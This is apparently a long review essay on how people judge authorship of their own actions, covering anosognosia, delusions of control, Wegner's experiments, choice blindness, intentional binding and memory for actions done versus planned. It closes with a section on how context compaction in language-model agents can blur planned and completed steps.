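Berti, Pia and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, mapped the brain damage in paralysed patients who insisted that they could move. Denial of paralysis was associated with damage to areas that programme movements, especially two premotor areas. Berti proposes that the patients still intend to move and predict the movement, but the damaged premotor cortex can no longer check the prediction against feedback. This fits the handle experiment well. But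 denial was also associated with damage to the somatosensory cortex, so some of these patients may have been missing feedback as well.

Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients form no intention to move, and so have no prediction for a motionless arm to contradict. This could explain why a patient doesn't notice a failure, but it is much worse at explaining why some patients say they have just moved.

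Researchers have looked for the missing intention by recording from muscles that still work. When a healthy person squeezes with one hand, the chest muscles on both sides tighten. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou review a 1994 study in which neither side tightened when a patient with anosognosia tried to squeeze with his weak hand. Heilman would predict this result, but the patient could apparently squeeze a little, which makes the diagnosis doubtful. In a later study by Berti's group, another patient tightened the muscle at the back of the neck on the paralysed side when asked to reach with that arm, as the healthy participant did.

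Jenkinson and colleagues tested planning more directly in 2009. They showed people pictures of a handle at various angles, asked how they would grasp it, and compared the answers with their actual grasps. For the paralysed hand, they compared the answers with the mirror image of the good hand's grasp. Eight patients with anosognosia and ten paralysed patients without it were equally accurate, at around 80%. The patients could therefore still plan movements of an arm they could not move. This is a problem for Heilman's account, but being able to plan a movement does not show that anyone mistakes the plan for the movement.

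### The motionless rubber hand

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested whether people mistake an intended movement for an actual one. They studied four paralysed patients with anosognosia and four without, using a realistic rubber hand that the patients took to be their own left hand. The patient either had to move the hand, expected an experimenter to move it, or expected no movement. The rubber hand either moved or stayed still, and the experimenter asked, "Did your left hand move?"

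When the hand stayed still, the patients with anosognosia were more likely to say it had moved if they had intended to move it themselves. If they had expected the experimenter to move it, they could see that it had not moved. The patients without anosognosia did not claim to have moved a motionless hand in any condition.

The paper reports U = 16, with a probability below 0.001. If the test used one score per patient, 16 is the highest value possible with two groups of four, and means that every patient with anosognosia scored above every patient without it. There are 70 ways to divide eight patients into two groups of four, so chance alone would produce that ordering with a probability of about 0.014. Such a test on eight scores therefore can't give a probability below 0.001. The difference between the groups is still striking, but eight patients can't support as much confidence as the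 published probability implies.

The sample was small, but the design makes missing feedback an unlikely explanation, because the same patients could see that the same hand was still when they had not tried to move it. The design also counts against spatial neglect as an explanation. Spatial neglect is a failure to notice things on one side, and it often accompanies anosognosia.

Anosognosia could still result from either outweighed feedback or a failed comparison. If the comparison were completely destroyed, trying to move and watching the result would never restore awareness, but sometimes it does. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a man with long-lasting anosognosia who strained to lift his limbs and exclaimed, "oh, dear me, it's not moving," though his awareness soon faded. In another study, doctors temporarily induced paralysis and anosognosia by injecting a barbiturate before epilepsy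 surgery. Three of the four patients became more aware after trying to move, and the fourth after also watching the arm. Cold water in the ear can also briefly restore awareness, perhaps by activating the surviving parts of the comparator.

These recoveries favour the explanation that feedback is outweighed, or at least that the comparator is damaged but still working. The two may be impossible to tell apart in practice, because a comparator that ignores all but very large errors would behave much like one that receives feedback with very little weight. Preston and Newport considered whether brain damage raises the size of mismatch needed to reach awareness in *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* (2014). They found that training healthy people with unreliable visual feedback made them worse at detecting errors in their own movements.

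### Why a video worked when the arm itself did not

In 2009 Fotopoulou and three colleagues reported that a woman with severe anosognosia suddenly and permanently recognised her paralysis after watching a video of herself. In the video, as Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe it, an examiner asked her to reach for the examiner's hand with her left. She reached with her right and then fell silent. When prompted, she admitted that she had used her right hand, but when asked whether she could do it with her left, she did nothing.

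The video may have helped because she was no longer trying to move when she watched it. She could have looked at the same arm during the interview, but her intention to move may have produced a prediction that outweighed what she saw. With the video, there would have been no such prediction. But a failed comparison would explain the result equally well, since you can recognise a motionless arm on a screen without comparing it with a motor prediction.

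The video also let her see herself as she might see another patient. Anthony Marcel and colleagues had found that some patients overestimate how well they can walk, but answer more accurately when an examiner asks, in effect, "How well could I walk if I were in your state?" The two questions require the same knowledge, so these patients must have some information about the paralysis that they do not use when thinking about themselves.

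A more mundane possibility is that the video put the evidence where the woman would notice it. When a camera faces a person, the left arm appears on the right of the picture, which would have helped if she tended to neglect things on her left. Her problem would then have been missing feedback after all, at least for vision.

This case doesn't show which explanation is right, because the video changed both the timing and the viewpoint, and she recovered so completely that the researchers could not then test the two separately. *Another perspective on anosognosia* describes using video with two more severely affected patients, and *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* notes that both regained awareness. They were 15 and 89 days past their strokes, still within the period when patients often recover without treatment. The woman in the first case, however, recovered so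 suddenly that coincidence is unlikely.

*Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* (Kim et al., 2025) found very mixed results across treatments. The more promising ones used video or had patients confront the difference between what they intended and what happened. Larger treatment trials would help.

### Hope, denial and faulty reasoning

In the 1950s Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn argued that anosognosia was a psychological defence against terrible news. The case of the woman who watched the video offers some support for the idea that motivation plays a role. Her mood became much worse once she knew she was paralysed, and she said afterwards that she had kept hoping she could move.

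The rubber-hand experiment does not rule out denial. When a patient expects an experimenter to move the hand and it stays still, admitting that it did not move does not imply that the patient is paralysed. A patient in denial could therefore answer correctly in that condition without distress, and answer wrongly only when the question became threatening.

But a defence against bad news does not explain why some patients acknowledge that a leg is paralysed but deny that an arm is. And if denial protected patients from distress, more distress should produce more denial. Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014) found the opposite in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. When they induced positive and negative emotions in patients under controlled conditions, the negative emotions improved awareness. Emotion seems to affect the condition, but probably not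 in the way that Weinstein and Kahn proposed.

V. S. Ramachandran suggested that patients have a general problem with detecting contradictions. The rubber-hand results count against this, because the patients noticed when the experimenter failed to move the hand as expected. Still, explaining the condition seems to require some problem beyond motor control. A faulty comparison could explain why a patient believes for a few seconds that an arm has moved, but not how the same patient can fall while getting out of bed and go on believing that nothing is wrong.

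The anatomy also points to more than one cause. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, studied 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes and linked anosognosia to damage or disconnection in the premotor system, a network involved in attention, and the limbic system, which is important for emotion and memory. An error in monitoring movement may start the false belief, and other damage may then stop the patient from correcting it.

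### Delusions of control

People with delusions of control make the opposite mistake, like the patient with schizophrenia who disowned the movements of their own fingers. They receive feedback from the movement, but researchers suspect that a fault in predicting that feedback makes the movement feel as if it came from outside.

Much of the evidence comes from sensory attenuation. *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis* (Leptourgos and Corlett, 2020) summarises several studies. In one, patients who had hallucinations or felt that outside forces controlled them did not feel their own touch as weaker than somebody else's. In another, 19 patients with schizophrenia overshot less than healthy people do in the force-matching test. Because the patients did better than the healthy participants, poor concentration can't easily explain the result. In a third study, with 14 patients, those who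 discounted less of the visual motion caused by their own eye movements had more severe delusions of control.

However, reduced attenuation also occurs in patients with hallucinations and in healthy people who are more prone to unusual beliefs, so it is not specific to these delusions. A weak prediction also explains at most why a movement feels unfamiliar. It doesn't explain why a person concludes that someone else is controlling the movement rather than that it was a twitch.

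A more serious difficulty is that people with schizophrenia sometimes claim too much agency. In a study of 30 patients, those with delusions of control were more likely to mistake another person's hand on a screen for their own. An imprecise prediction could explain this, because it would make any similar hand hard to rule out. It is less able to explain why 30 patients in another study reported an excessive sense of agency even over events that happened before they acted.

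Leptourgos and Corlett suggest that the brain judges agency by predicting the results of its own commands and by weighing the possible causes of an event, including the self. If the predictions become unreliable, the brain may rely too heavily on its expectations about causes. The same patient might then disown a movement while making it and later take credit for an event that somebody else caused. The hypothesis is designed to reconcile conflicting results, and it still needs experiments that measure both kinds of error in the same people.

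## When people infer authorship from the result

Leptourgos and Corlett suggest that the brain weighs the possible causes of an event, and that this need not involve the motor system. Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), argue that people feel they willed an action when they take one of their own thoughts to be its cause. They ask the reader to imagine watching a tree on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this happened again, you would probably start to feel that you were moving the branch. On their theory, you know about your own arm in much the same way. You have a thought about what it will do, find that it does it, and conclude that the thought was the cause.

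### Three conditions

In Wegner and Wheatley's account, the thought must come shortly before the action (priority), fit the action (consistency) and be its only apparent cause (exclusivity). You would not feel responsible for the branch if it moved before you thought of it, if a different branch moved, or if you noticed a lumberjack shaking the trunk.

Wegner and Wheatley guess that a thought has to come within about 3 seconds before an action to add much to the feeling of having acted, which is roughly how long the mind stays on one reading of an ambiguous picture. They put the upper limit at 30 seconds, roughly how long people can remember something without rehearsing it. If they are right, a plan made days ahead adds little to the feeling unless it comes back to mind at the time.

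The comparator model compares the result with a prediction derived from the command, whereas Wegner and Wheatley's theory compares it with a conscious thought, so the inference could work the same way if no command had ever existed. Their theory predicts that people will claim an action they didn't perform when a thought happens to precede a matching event. It also predicts that they will deny an action they did perform when it matches no earlier thought, or when somebody else could have caused it. Dowsers, for example, turn the rod with small movements of their wrists, but the rod's response is so hard to predict that it matches nothing they had in mind, and they conclude that it moved by itself.

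### The I Spy experiment

Wegner and Wheatley tested priority with a picture of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*. A student sat facing a confederate, who the student thought was another participant. Both rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor in slow circles over the picture. After 30 seconds, they heard ten seconds of music through headphones, which was their signal to stop somewhere. Each then marked a line from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop").

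On each trial the student also heard a word, such as "swan", supposedly as a distraction. The confederate heard neither these words nor the music. On most trials the confederate let the student choose where to stop, but on four trials the confederate received recorded instructions to steer the cursor to a particular toy and stop there. The student heard that toy's name 30 seconds before the stop, 5 seconds before, 1 second before or 1 second after.

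Shepherd (2015) reports in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* that the average rating for these forced stops was 44 when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when it came 5 seconds before. Ratings were also high when the word came 1 second before the stop, and fell again when it came after. When the students were free to stop where they liked, their average rating was 56.

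Hearing a toy named might have led the students to steer towards it. Wegner and Wheatley checked this on the free trials, where the cursor stopped an average of 7.60 cm from a toy when the student had just heard its name and 7.83 cm away when the word referred to something else. The difference was not statistically significant.

The evidence is weaker than the study's fame suggests. Fifty-one students took part, but the confederate sometimes failed to force the stop, so only 27 to 40 students gave usable ratings at each timing, and only eight did so at all four. The test for the rise and fall in ratings gave a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak support for a claim about the nature of the will.

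Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, and Mylopoulos (2015), in *Conscious intention*, object that ratings near the middle of the scale suggest uncertainty, not a feeling of having intended the stop. This is a fair objection to concluding that the experiment created an experience of will. But the students rated their free stops no higher. With two people's fingers on one board, they apparently could not tell who had made a given stop, and a well-timed word was enough to change their judgement.

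The students may also have contributed to the result. In interviews afterwards, they often said they had searched the picture for the toy they heard named. A student who had just found the swan and felt the board moving towards it might have helped it along or chosen not to resist. The distance check can't rule this out, because it covers only trials in which the confederate was not steering.

### Later tests of the theory

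In a follow-up, Wegner and two colleagues had participants sit facing a mirror while a confederate put gloved arms where the participants' own arms should have been. Participants who heard each instruction as the hands carried it out rated their control at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. Both ratings are below the midpoint, and the participants knew that the arms were not theirs. Nahmias suspects the ratings were low because participants did not feel their bodies move.

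Henk Aarts, Ruud Custers and Wegner avoided the problem of the shared board. Participants tried to stop a square moving around a screen, knowing that the computer might stop it instead. They judged themselves more responsible for the stop if the experimenters had briefly shown them beforehand where the square would stop.

In *Unconscious modulation of the conscious experience of voluntary control* (2007), participants pressed keys, and stimuli they could not control appeared afterwards. Participants overestimated their control when a hidden prime had brought the coming stimulus to mind just before the key press, apparently whether or not they had noticed the prime.

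This last claim has not held up well. The original experimenters sorted participants into aware and unaware groups only after testing how well they could see the primes. Because such tests are noisy, some people who could see the primes would have scored badly by chance and ended up in the unaware group. Researchers who repeated the experiment adjusted the visibility of the primes for each person beforehand. They found that word primes affected felt control only when people consciously saw them, and they found no effect with pictures. Almost 40% of the ratings in both versions were zero, so many participants may never have felt that they controlled anything.

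Nahmias also doubts that the three conditions are sufficient or necessary. He cites Oliver Sacks's patient Christina, who lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move by watching herself. Her intentions came before her movements, matched them and were their only apparent cause, yet she described feeling disembodied. And a skilled musician may feel fully in charge of a passage without thinking of each note in advance. But Nahmias accepts that all three conditions contribute to the normal experience.

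The experiments support the claim that when the facts are unclear, a matching thought makes people more inclined to say they were responsible. Wegner and Wheatley's conclusion that the experience of will is an illusion goes well beyond any of this evidence. Shepherd points out that visual experience can also go wrong in many ways, but nobody should conclude that people are systematically wrong about what they see.

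### Taking another hand for one's own, or one's own words for another's

In 1963 the psychologist Torsten Nielsen showed that people can trust their eyes enough to mistake another person's hand for their own. His participants drew along a straight line with a gloved hand inside a box, watching through an opening. On some trials a mirror instead showed them the experimenter's hand, in the same glove and the same place. When the experimenter's hand veered right, the participants steered their own hand left to correct it. They therefore drew lines that went left while believing that their hand was straying to the right. Some blamed the apparent error on tiredness or inattention.

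Nielsen's participants believed their hand had made the deviation, but they did not claim to have intended it, and they looked for reasons why their hand had not moved as they wanted. They were right about what they had intended but mistaken about what their hand had done. Fourneret and Jeannerod's tracing experiments adapted this one, replacing the mirror with a computer.

Facilitated communication led people to the opposite error. A facilitator steadies the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak, often a person with autism, while that person supposedly types. Many facilitators believed that the words came from the other person, and some of the messages accused relatives of abuse. In 1993 Douglas Wheeler and colleagues showed the facilitator and the disabled person pictures that the other could not see. When the pictures differed, the typed answer never matched the disabled person's picture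 and often matched the facilitator's.

Wegner and Valerie Fuller reproduced the effect with students. Each student rested their fingers on two keys, "yes" and "no", with a confederate's fingers on top. The experimenters told the student to sense the confederate's unconscious muscle movements and press the keys on the confederate's behalf. The questions were easy, such as whether Washington is the capital of the United States. The confederate heard none of the questions, but the students answered 87% correctly and credited the confederate with 37% of the influence over the answers.

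This supports the exclusivity condition better than I Spy supports priority, because the students had the knowledge and pressed the keys, while the confederate contributed nothing. Even so, the students took most of the credit. Professional facilitators had stronger reasons to credit the other person, including being trained to believe that person was speaking and strongly wanting it to be true.

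### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues used a similar substitution to study choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After each choice, the experimenter usually slid the chosen photograph across the table, and sometimes asked the participant to look at the photograph and explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

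Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches, even counting those they only later said they had suspected. When they missed a switch, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. One said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wore none. The researchers called this choice blindness.

The command here was pointing at a photograph, which the participants had done only seconds earlier. They may have forgotten which face they pointed at, or remembered it but never checked the memory against the photograph in their hand. The experiment can't easily separate these explanations. It does show that many people will accept an outcome that looks like the result of their choice as evidence of what they chose. That is normally sensible, because the photograph someone is handed is usually the one they chose.

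Telling people they pressed the wrong key can change their minds about who caused a sound. In *Feedback about action performed can alter the sense of self-agency* (Kumar, Manjaly and Miyapuram, 2014), participants first learned to press one key for the letter H and another for N, with a different tone following each key. In the test, a tick or a cross appeared after each key press, followed by one of the tones. The tick or cross was false on 40% of trials. Participants also believed that someone in the next room could produce the tones.

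After each trial, participants said whether they had produced the tone, and the researchers scored their answers as 1 for yes, 0.5 for maybe and 0 for no. These are the average scores for correct key presses in the first experiment, which had 15 participants.

| Tone after a correct key press | True feedback (tick) | False feedback (cross) |
|---|---|---|
| The tone that key normally produced | 0.81 | 0.28 |
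| The other key's tone | 0.18 | 0.68 |

A false cross thus reversed the pattern. Kumar and colleagues think the participants changed their prediction of the tone to match the key they now believed they had pressed. But the participants could equally have reasoned afterwards that a mistake should lead to the other tone.

In a second experiment, the researchers also asked participants how often they thought they had answered correctly. Participants had in fact been correct about 95% of the time. The 13 who believed the feedback estimated 66% on average, close to the proportion of feedback that was true. Between them, they had taken hundreds of correct key presses for errors because the feedback on the screen contradicted what they had done. The two who did not believe the feedback estimated over 95%.

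### What the typists' fingers recorded

In all these experiments, people might have had no accurate record of what they did. Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump showed in 2010 that a person can keep an accurate record and still give a wrong report. They asked skilled typists to type words that appeared one at a time, and displayed the typing on a screen. The computer secretly corrected some mistakes and inserted mistakes into some correctly typed words.

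Logan and Crump asked the typists whether they had typed each word correctly, and also timed their keystrokes. Typists normally slow down just after they hit a wrong key, so the timing shows whether some part of the typing system has registered a mistake, whatever the typist says.

| Key struck | Letter on the screen | Usual report | Next keystroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Correct | Normal speed |
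| Wrong | Wrong | Mistake | Slower |
| Wrong | Right, because the computer corrected it | Correct | Slower |
| Right | Wrong, because the computer changed it | Mistake | Normal speed |

Typists' reports about their own typing matched what appeared on the screen. They took credit for the computer's corrections and accepted blame for the mistakes it inserted. But their typing speed depended on the keys they had pressed, so they slowed down after their own mistakes, even when the computer had hidden them, and not after mistakes the computer had inserted.

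The typists may have been answering a question about the word rather than about their fingers. An ordinary computer screen shows exactly which keys you pressed, so people have little reason to distinguish the two. To address this, Logan and Crump warned typists in the last of their three experiments that the computer might interfere, and let them say when it had. The typists still took credit for many of the computer's corrections.

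Logan and Crump conclude that typists detect errors in two ways. An outer loop chooses the words and checks the screen, while an inner loop controls the fingers and checks the keystrokes. Other evidence suggests that typists use knowledge of the keyboard that they struggle to report. In *Do you know where your fingers have been?* (2010), skilled typists judged the direction from one letter to another on the keyboard. Those who had to imagine the keyboard were slower and less accurate than those who could type the letters first.

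So a false report does not prove that the system lacks the information needed for a true one. An observer could have used the typists' slowing to identify which mistakes were really theirs. And even if a test showed that the fingers respond correctly to every error, the typist's account could still be unreliable.

### Combining the body's evidence with everything else

In 2008, Matthis Synofzik, Gottfried Vosgerau and Albert Newen proposed a compromise between the comparator model and Wegner's theory. In the first step, signals from the motor system and the senses produce a feeling of agency, which needs no concept of a self. In the second, the person judges who acted, using that feeling along with intentions, background beliefs and the social situation. Each source counts for more when it is more reliable.

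This fits most of the results above. Wegner and Fuller's students could have had a normal feeling of pressing the keys and still judged that someone else had contributed to the answers. Logan and Crump's typists are a little harder to explain, because the signal that slowed their fingers after a mistake seems to have had little effect on their judgement. Either that signal never reached the second step, or it did and what they saw on the screen outweighed it.

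Critics complained that the account did not say how the brain sets the weights. Legaspi, He and Toyoizumi (2019), in *Synthetic agency*, describe Bayesian cue integration as the mathematical answer. In its simplest form, each source gives an estimate of the same quantity, and its weight is the inverse of its variance. Suppose b is the direction in which your hand moved according to your body, s is the direction according to a screen, and their standard deviations are σ_b and σ_s. The combined estimate is

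m = w × b + (1 − w) × s

where the weight on the body is

w = (1/σ_b²) / (1/σ_b² + 1/σ_s²).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that your hand moves 10 degrees to the left while a false display shows it going straight ahead. Your sense of your hand's direction is noisy, with a standard deviation of 8 degrees, and the display is clear, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Then w is (1/64) / (1/64 + 1/4), or about 0.06, and the combined estimate is about 0.6 degrees to the left. You would say that your hand went almost straight. If the display were blurred, with a standard deviation of 16 degrees, w would rise to 0.8 and you would judge that your hand went 8 degrees to the left.

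The formula gives the most precise answer possible if both sources are unbiased measurements of the same movement. In Nielsen's experiment they were not, because the participants were looking at someone else's hand. The brain should therefore consider whether two signals have the same cause before combining them. In the example, random error alone would produce a typical gap of √(8² + 2²), or about 8.2 degrees, between the body's estimate and the screen's, so a gap of 10 degrees is no reason to suspect the screen. If the body's standard deviation were only 2 degrees, the typical gap would be about 2.8 degrees, and a gap of 10 would be a good reason to think that something was wrong. So a noisy record of your own movement gets little weight and also makes it hard to detect tampering with the other source.

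Legaspi and colleagues describe a model that includes this causal step. It uses mathematics also used to explain ventriloquism, in which people hear the voice coming from the dummy's mouth because they take the sound and the moving lips to have one cause. The model compares how confident the brain should be that the action caused the outcome with how confident it should be that the two were unrelated. The result depends heavily on prior beliefs. In their example, a boy fires a toy gun and misses, but the target falls anyway. He will probably conclude that he hit it if he is alone, but he has reason to doubt this if other children are shooting too.

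There is some direct evidence that people weigh these sources by reliability. Moore cites an experiment by Synofzik and colleagues in which people with schizophrenia relied more on what they saw, and less on internal signals, than other people did. Internal predictions seem less reliable in people with schizophrenia, so this result roughly fits the formula. But Moore says the theory needs more thorough testing. To answer Carruthers's complaint about weighting models, researchers would have to measure the reliability of each source separately.

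### Measuring agency through the perception of time

People who are asked whether they caused something may reason about the answer, so researchers have looked for signs of the sense of agency that do not require asking. The most popular is intentional binding, the tendency to perceive a voluntary action and its effect as closer together in time than they were.

Haggard (2026) explains the standard method in *Sense of Agency*. You watch a rotating clock hand, press a key when you like, and hear a tone 250 milliseconds later. In some blocks of trials you report where the hand was when you pressed the key, and in others where it was when you heard the tone. The experimenter compares these answers with those from trials in which you only press the key or only hear the tone.

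In the original 2002 experiment, the key press seemed to happen 15 milliseconds later than on the comparison trials and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so a gap of 250 milliseconds felt like 189. When a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex made the finger twitch instead, the twitch seemed to happen 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the gap felt like 308. The brain seemed to shorten the perceived time between an action and its effect only when the person meant to act.

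A 2008 experiment by Moore and Haggard suggests that prediction and later inference both contribute. When a key press usually produced a tone, participants perceived the press as happening later even on trials without a tone, so expecting the tone was enough to cause the shift. When a tone was less likely, the shift occurred only if the tone sounded, so the tone must have changed the perceived time of a press that had already happened.

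Beliefs about causes also affect binding. In 2011 Andrea Desantis and colleagues led participants to believe that either they or another person would trigger the tone. In fact the participants always triggered it. Binding was stronger when participants believed they were responsible, although their movements and the tones were the same in both cases.

Binding may not require an action. Wiesing (2024) describes a 2019 experiment in which Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to give people the same sights and touch sensations whether they pressed a button or only watched a virtual hand press it. Binding was equally strong in both conditions. The team concluded that the effect comes from perceiving one event as the cause of another, whether or not anyone intended it.

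Haggard cites a meta-analysis that seems to contradict this, since it found significantly weaker binding when people watch somebody else act. But most such experiments do not give observers the sensations that the person acting would have, so some of the difference may come from those sensations and not from the intention. At the least, binding alone is poor evidence that people sensed their own command.

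Binding also does not reliably match people's reports of agency. Mariano (2026) gave participants a virtual body and compared active movements with passive ones. Participants reported more agency when they moved actively, whether or not the virtual hands moved with them. Binding appeared only when the virtual hands copied their real movements and the effect followed within 200 milliseconds. A researcher who measured only binding would have concluded that people with an unresponsive virtual body had no sense of agency, even though they reported having one.

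## Remembering whether an action was done or only planned

A comparator can register an error when the feedback arrives, but people often have to say from memory, hours or weeks later, what they did. A memory of planning to take a pill can be hard to tell from a memory of taking it. Language-model agents have a related problem on long tasks, because the harness periodically replaces the record of their actions with a summary.

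### How people judge where a memory came from

In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the idea of reality monitoring, which is how people distinguish memories of events they perceived from memories of things they only thought or imagined. In a column for the Association for Psychological Science, Johnson traces the idea to a worry about the view that people use general knowledge to construct part of what they perceive and remember. If they do, something must stop them from filling their memories with inventions.

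In 1993 Johnson and two colleagues proposed a broader theory, the source-monitoring framework, in which memories carry no label of origin and people infer the origin from a memory's qualities. Memories of real events tend to contain more sensory detail and more information about time and place, while those of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them. If you remember the bitter taste and the cold water, you probably took the pill. Most of these judgements are quick and automatic, but according to the encyclopedia article *Source Monitoring*, people usually check more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences.

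Suppose, for example, that memories of performed actions have an average vividness of 7 and memories of imagined actions an average of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who accepts any memory above 5.5 as real will wrongly accept about 7% of the imagined actions and wrongly reject about 7% of the performed ones. If repeated imagining raises the average for imagined actions to 5, the person will accept about 31% of them. Raising the threshold to 6.5 brings that back down to 7%, but the person will then reject 31% of the actions they really performed. So being more cautious reduces false claims of action but increases false denials.

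Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, found that healthy volunteers mistook imagined items for real ones more often than the reverse. The volunteers also remembered an item's source less accurately when they had only thought at the time than when they had spoken, which suggests that acting leaves a more useful memory than thinking does.

### Keeping track of what is already done

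Koriat and Ben-Zur (1988), in *Remembering that I did it*, study a narrower task called output monitoring, which is judging whether you have already carried out a planned action. Mistakes can cause an omission, as when you skip a pill because you wrongly believe you have taken it, or a repetition, as when you take it again because you wrongly believe you haven't.

People can cancel a plan as they complete it, or work out later whether they carried it out. Koriat and Ben-Zur give the example of a secretary with a message for Mr Jones. She might tear up her note once she has delivered the message, or check her memo pad for the note the next time she sees him. Koriat and Ben-Zur suggest that the mind might cancel a plan by erasing it, tagging it, letting it fade, or moving a pointer to the next plan in a queue, but they found no conclusive evidence for any of these.

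People often don't rely on memory to tell whether they have done something. When Koriat and Ben-Zur asked 25 young people whether they had put their shoes on that morning, most answered by noticing that they had shoes on. This kind of check, a read-back, works only for actions with lasting effects. People are more likely to tell a joke twice than to lock a door twice, probably because they can check the door but a joke leaves nothing to inspect. The interviewees estimated that about 10% of the times they passed on a message, story or joke, they found they had already done so. This estimate is rough because people can count only the mistakes they discover.

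To know whether they have done a routine action, people have to remember the particular occasion. Some interviewees recalled an irrelevant detail, such as dropping the keys, to confirm that they had locked the door. Such a detail shows that the memory is from that morning and not an earlier one.

Koriat, Ben-Zur and Sheffer (1988), in *Telling the Same Story Twice*, tested output monitoring in younger and older adults. In one experiment, 30 people in each group learned a list of 24 words and recalled them aloud, three times over. They then learned and recalled a second list, and sorted its words into those they had recalled and those they had not.

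| | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of words recalled from the first list | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Chance of repeating a recalled word | 13% | 20% |
| Recalled words they said they had not recalled | 8% | 35% |
| Unrecalled words they said they had recalled | 5% | 7% |

The older adults were much worse at recognising what they had done, but not significantly more likely to claim to have done something they had not. Those who made more false denials also tended to repeat more words, with a correlation of 0.40. This supports the idea that older people repeat themselves because they don't know they have already said something, rather than because they can't stop themselves.

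But recalling a word is a very small action, and few people plan it in advance. Koriat, Ben-Zur and Druch (1991) acknowledge in *The contextualization of input and output events in memory* that people monitor their own actions well in many laboratory studies, yet often forget or doubt that they have done something in everyday life.

### Imagining an action, or watching someone else do it

Planning an action usually involves imagining it, and imagining it can create a false memory of having done it. Goff and Roediger studied this effect in two experiments, each with three sessions (*Imagination inflation for action events*, 1998). In the first session, participants heard simple instructions such as "Break the toothpick." They performed some of the actions, imagined performing others, and only listened to the rest. In the second session, between ten minutes and two weeks later, they imagined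 actions one, three or five times, including some new ones. In the final session, they had to say which actions came from the first session and whether they had performed, imagined or only heard each one.

The more often participants had imagined an action, the more likely they were to wrongly remember performing it in the first session. Goff and Roediger called this imagination inflation. It occurred even for actions that had not come up in the first session.

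Thomas and Loftus (2002), in *Creating bizarre false memories through imagination*, used a similar design with 210 participants and included strange actions such as sitting on dice. False memories again became more common the more often participants imagined an action. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants walked around a campus, performing some actions and imagining others. Two weeks later, some falsely remembered performing both ordinary and bizarre actions that they had imagined only once, so the effect doesn't require a laboratory or repeated imagining.

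In *Observation Inflation* (2010), Isabel Lindner and three colleagues found that watching someone else perform an action can have the same effect. In three experiments, participants watched another person perform actions, including some they had not performed themselves, and later had to say which they had done. They often said they had performed actions they had only watched. According to Memory Key's *Have I done it*, the test came two weeks after the watching, and the effect persisted even when the experimenters warned participants about it.

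Researchers have repeated both effects but disagree about what changes their size. The student study *The effect of imagination inflation on memory* tested 90 people and found that warnings did not reduce imagination inflation. It cites two earlier studies in which warnings did help when given just before the test, a week or two after the imagining. The student study left only half an hour between its phases, which might explain the difference. Lindner, Schain and colleagues (2012), in *When Do We Confuse Self and Other in Action Memory?*, found that people falsely remembered doing fewer of the actor's actions when the actor belonged to a different social group.

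The cause is also in dispute. Lindner's team suspected that watching an action makes the brain simulate performing it, which would leave a memory with some of the motor detail of a real action. But Lange, Hollins and Bach (2017), in *Testing the Motor Simulation Account of Source Errors for Actions in Recall*, found no support for this in three experiments. The source-monitoring framework can explain these errors without motor simulation, because seeing someone squeeze a sponge already supplies much of the detail people look for in a memory of squeezing it. Familiarity may also contribute, since an action you have imagined five times comes to mind easily, and you may take that ease as a sign you did it.

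Nichols and Loftus (2019), in *Who is susceptible in three false memory tasks?*, found that forming false memories in one kind of test does not reliably predict forming them in another, which makes it hard to know whose memory to trust.

### When an agent's history becomes a summary

A language-model agent can do better than this as long as its calls and tool results remain in the context. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) gave several models a version of the human test, asking whether they had read a word or produced it themselves. Every model correctly identified every word it had produced, because the word was still in the context. For words they had read, accuracy ranged from about chance for one small model to 100% for a large one, and many errors began when a model misread the word.

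Agents lose this advantage in long tasks. A context holds a limited amount of text, and models often perform worse long before it is full. Many harnesses therefore use compaction, in which a language model, often the same one, rewrites the older part of the history as a short summary. The agent continues from its instructions, the summary and the last few messages. The next compaction summarises this summary along with later messages.

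Before compaction, the context of the shop's agent might contain the model's remark "Next I'll refund $40 on order A17", or it might contain a tool call followed by a tool result. The harness's labels distinguish the two. A compressor that writes short notes could turn either one into "Refund $40 on order A17", and an agent reading that note can't tell whether the refund was planned or completed. Tool results counted as feedback because the harness wrote them, so they lose that status in a summary written entirely by a model.

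Compaction prompts often encourage this mixing. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 request decisions or next steps, and most of those also request facts. One section of the prompt in *ACON* (2025) combines progress, decisions, outcomes and the reasons for actions, although a separate section lists completed subtasks. The prompt in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) requires the model to state what it has and has not done, and to quote important command output word for word where possible. This should help, but only if the model puts each step under the right heading.

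A completed step can also reappear as an instruction after compaction. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file unchanged. The agent had finished the edit when compaction began, but the summary contained an instruction to remove the function everywhere. The agent followed it, and the program broke.

### The markers that the model learned to write

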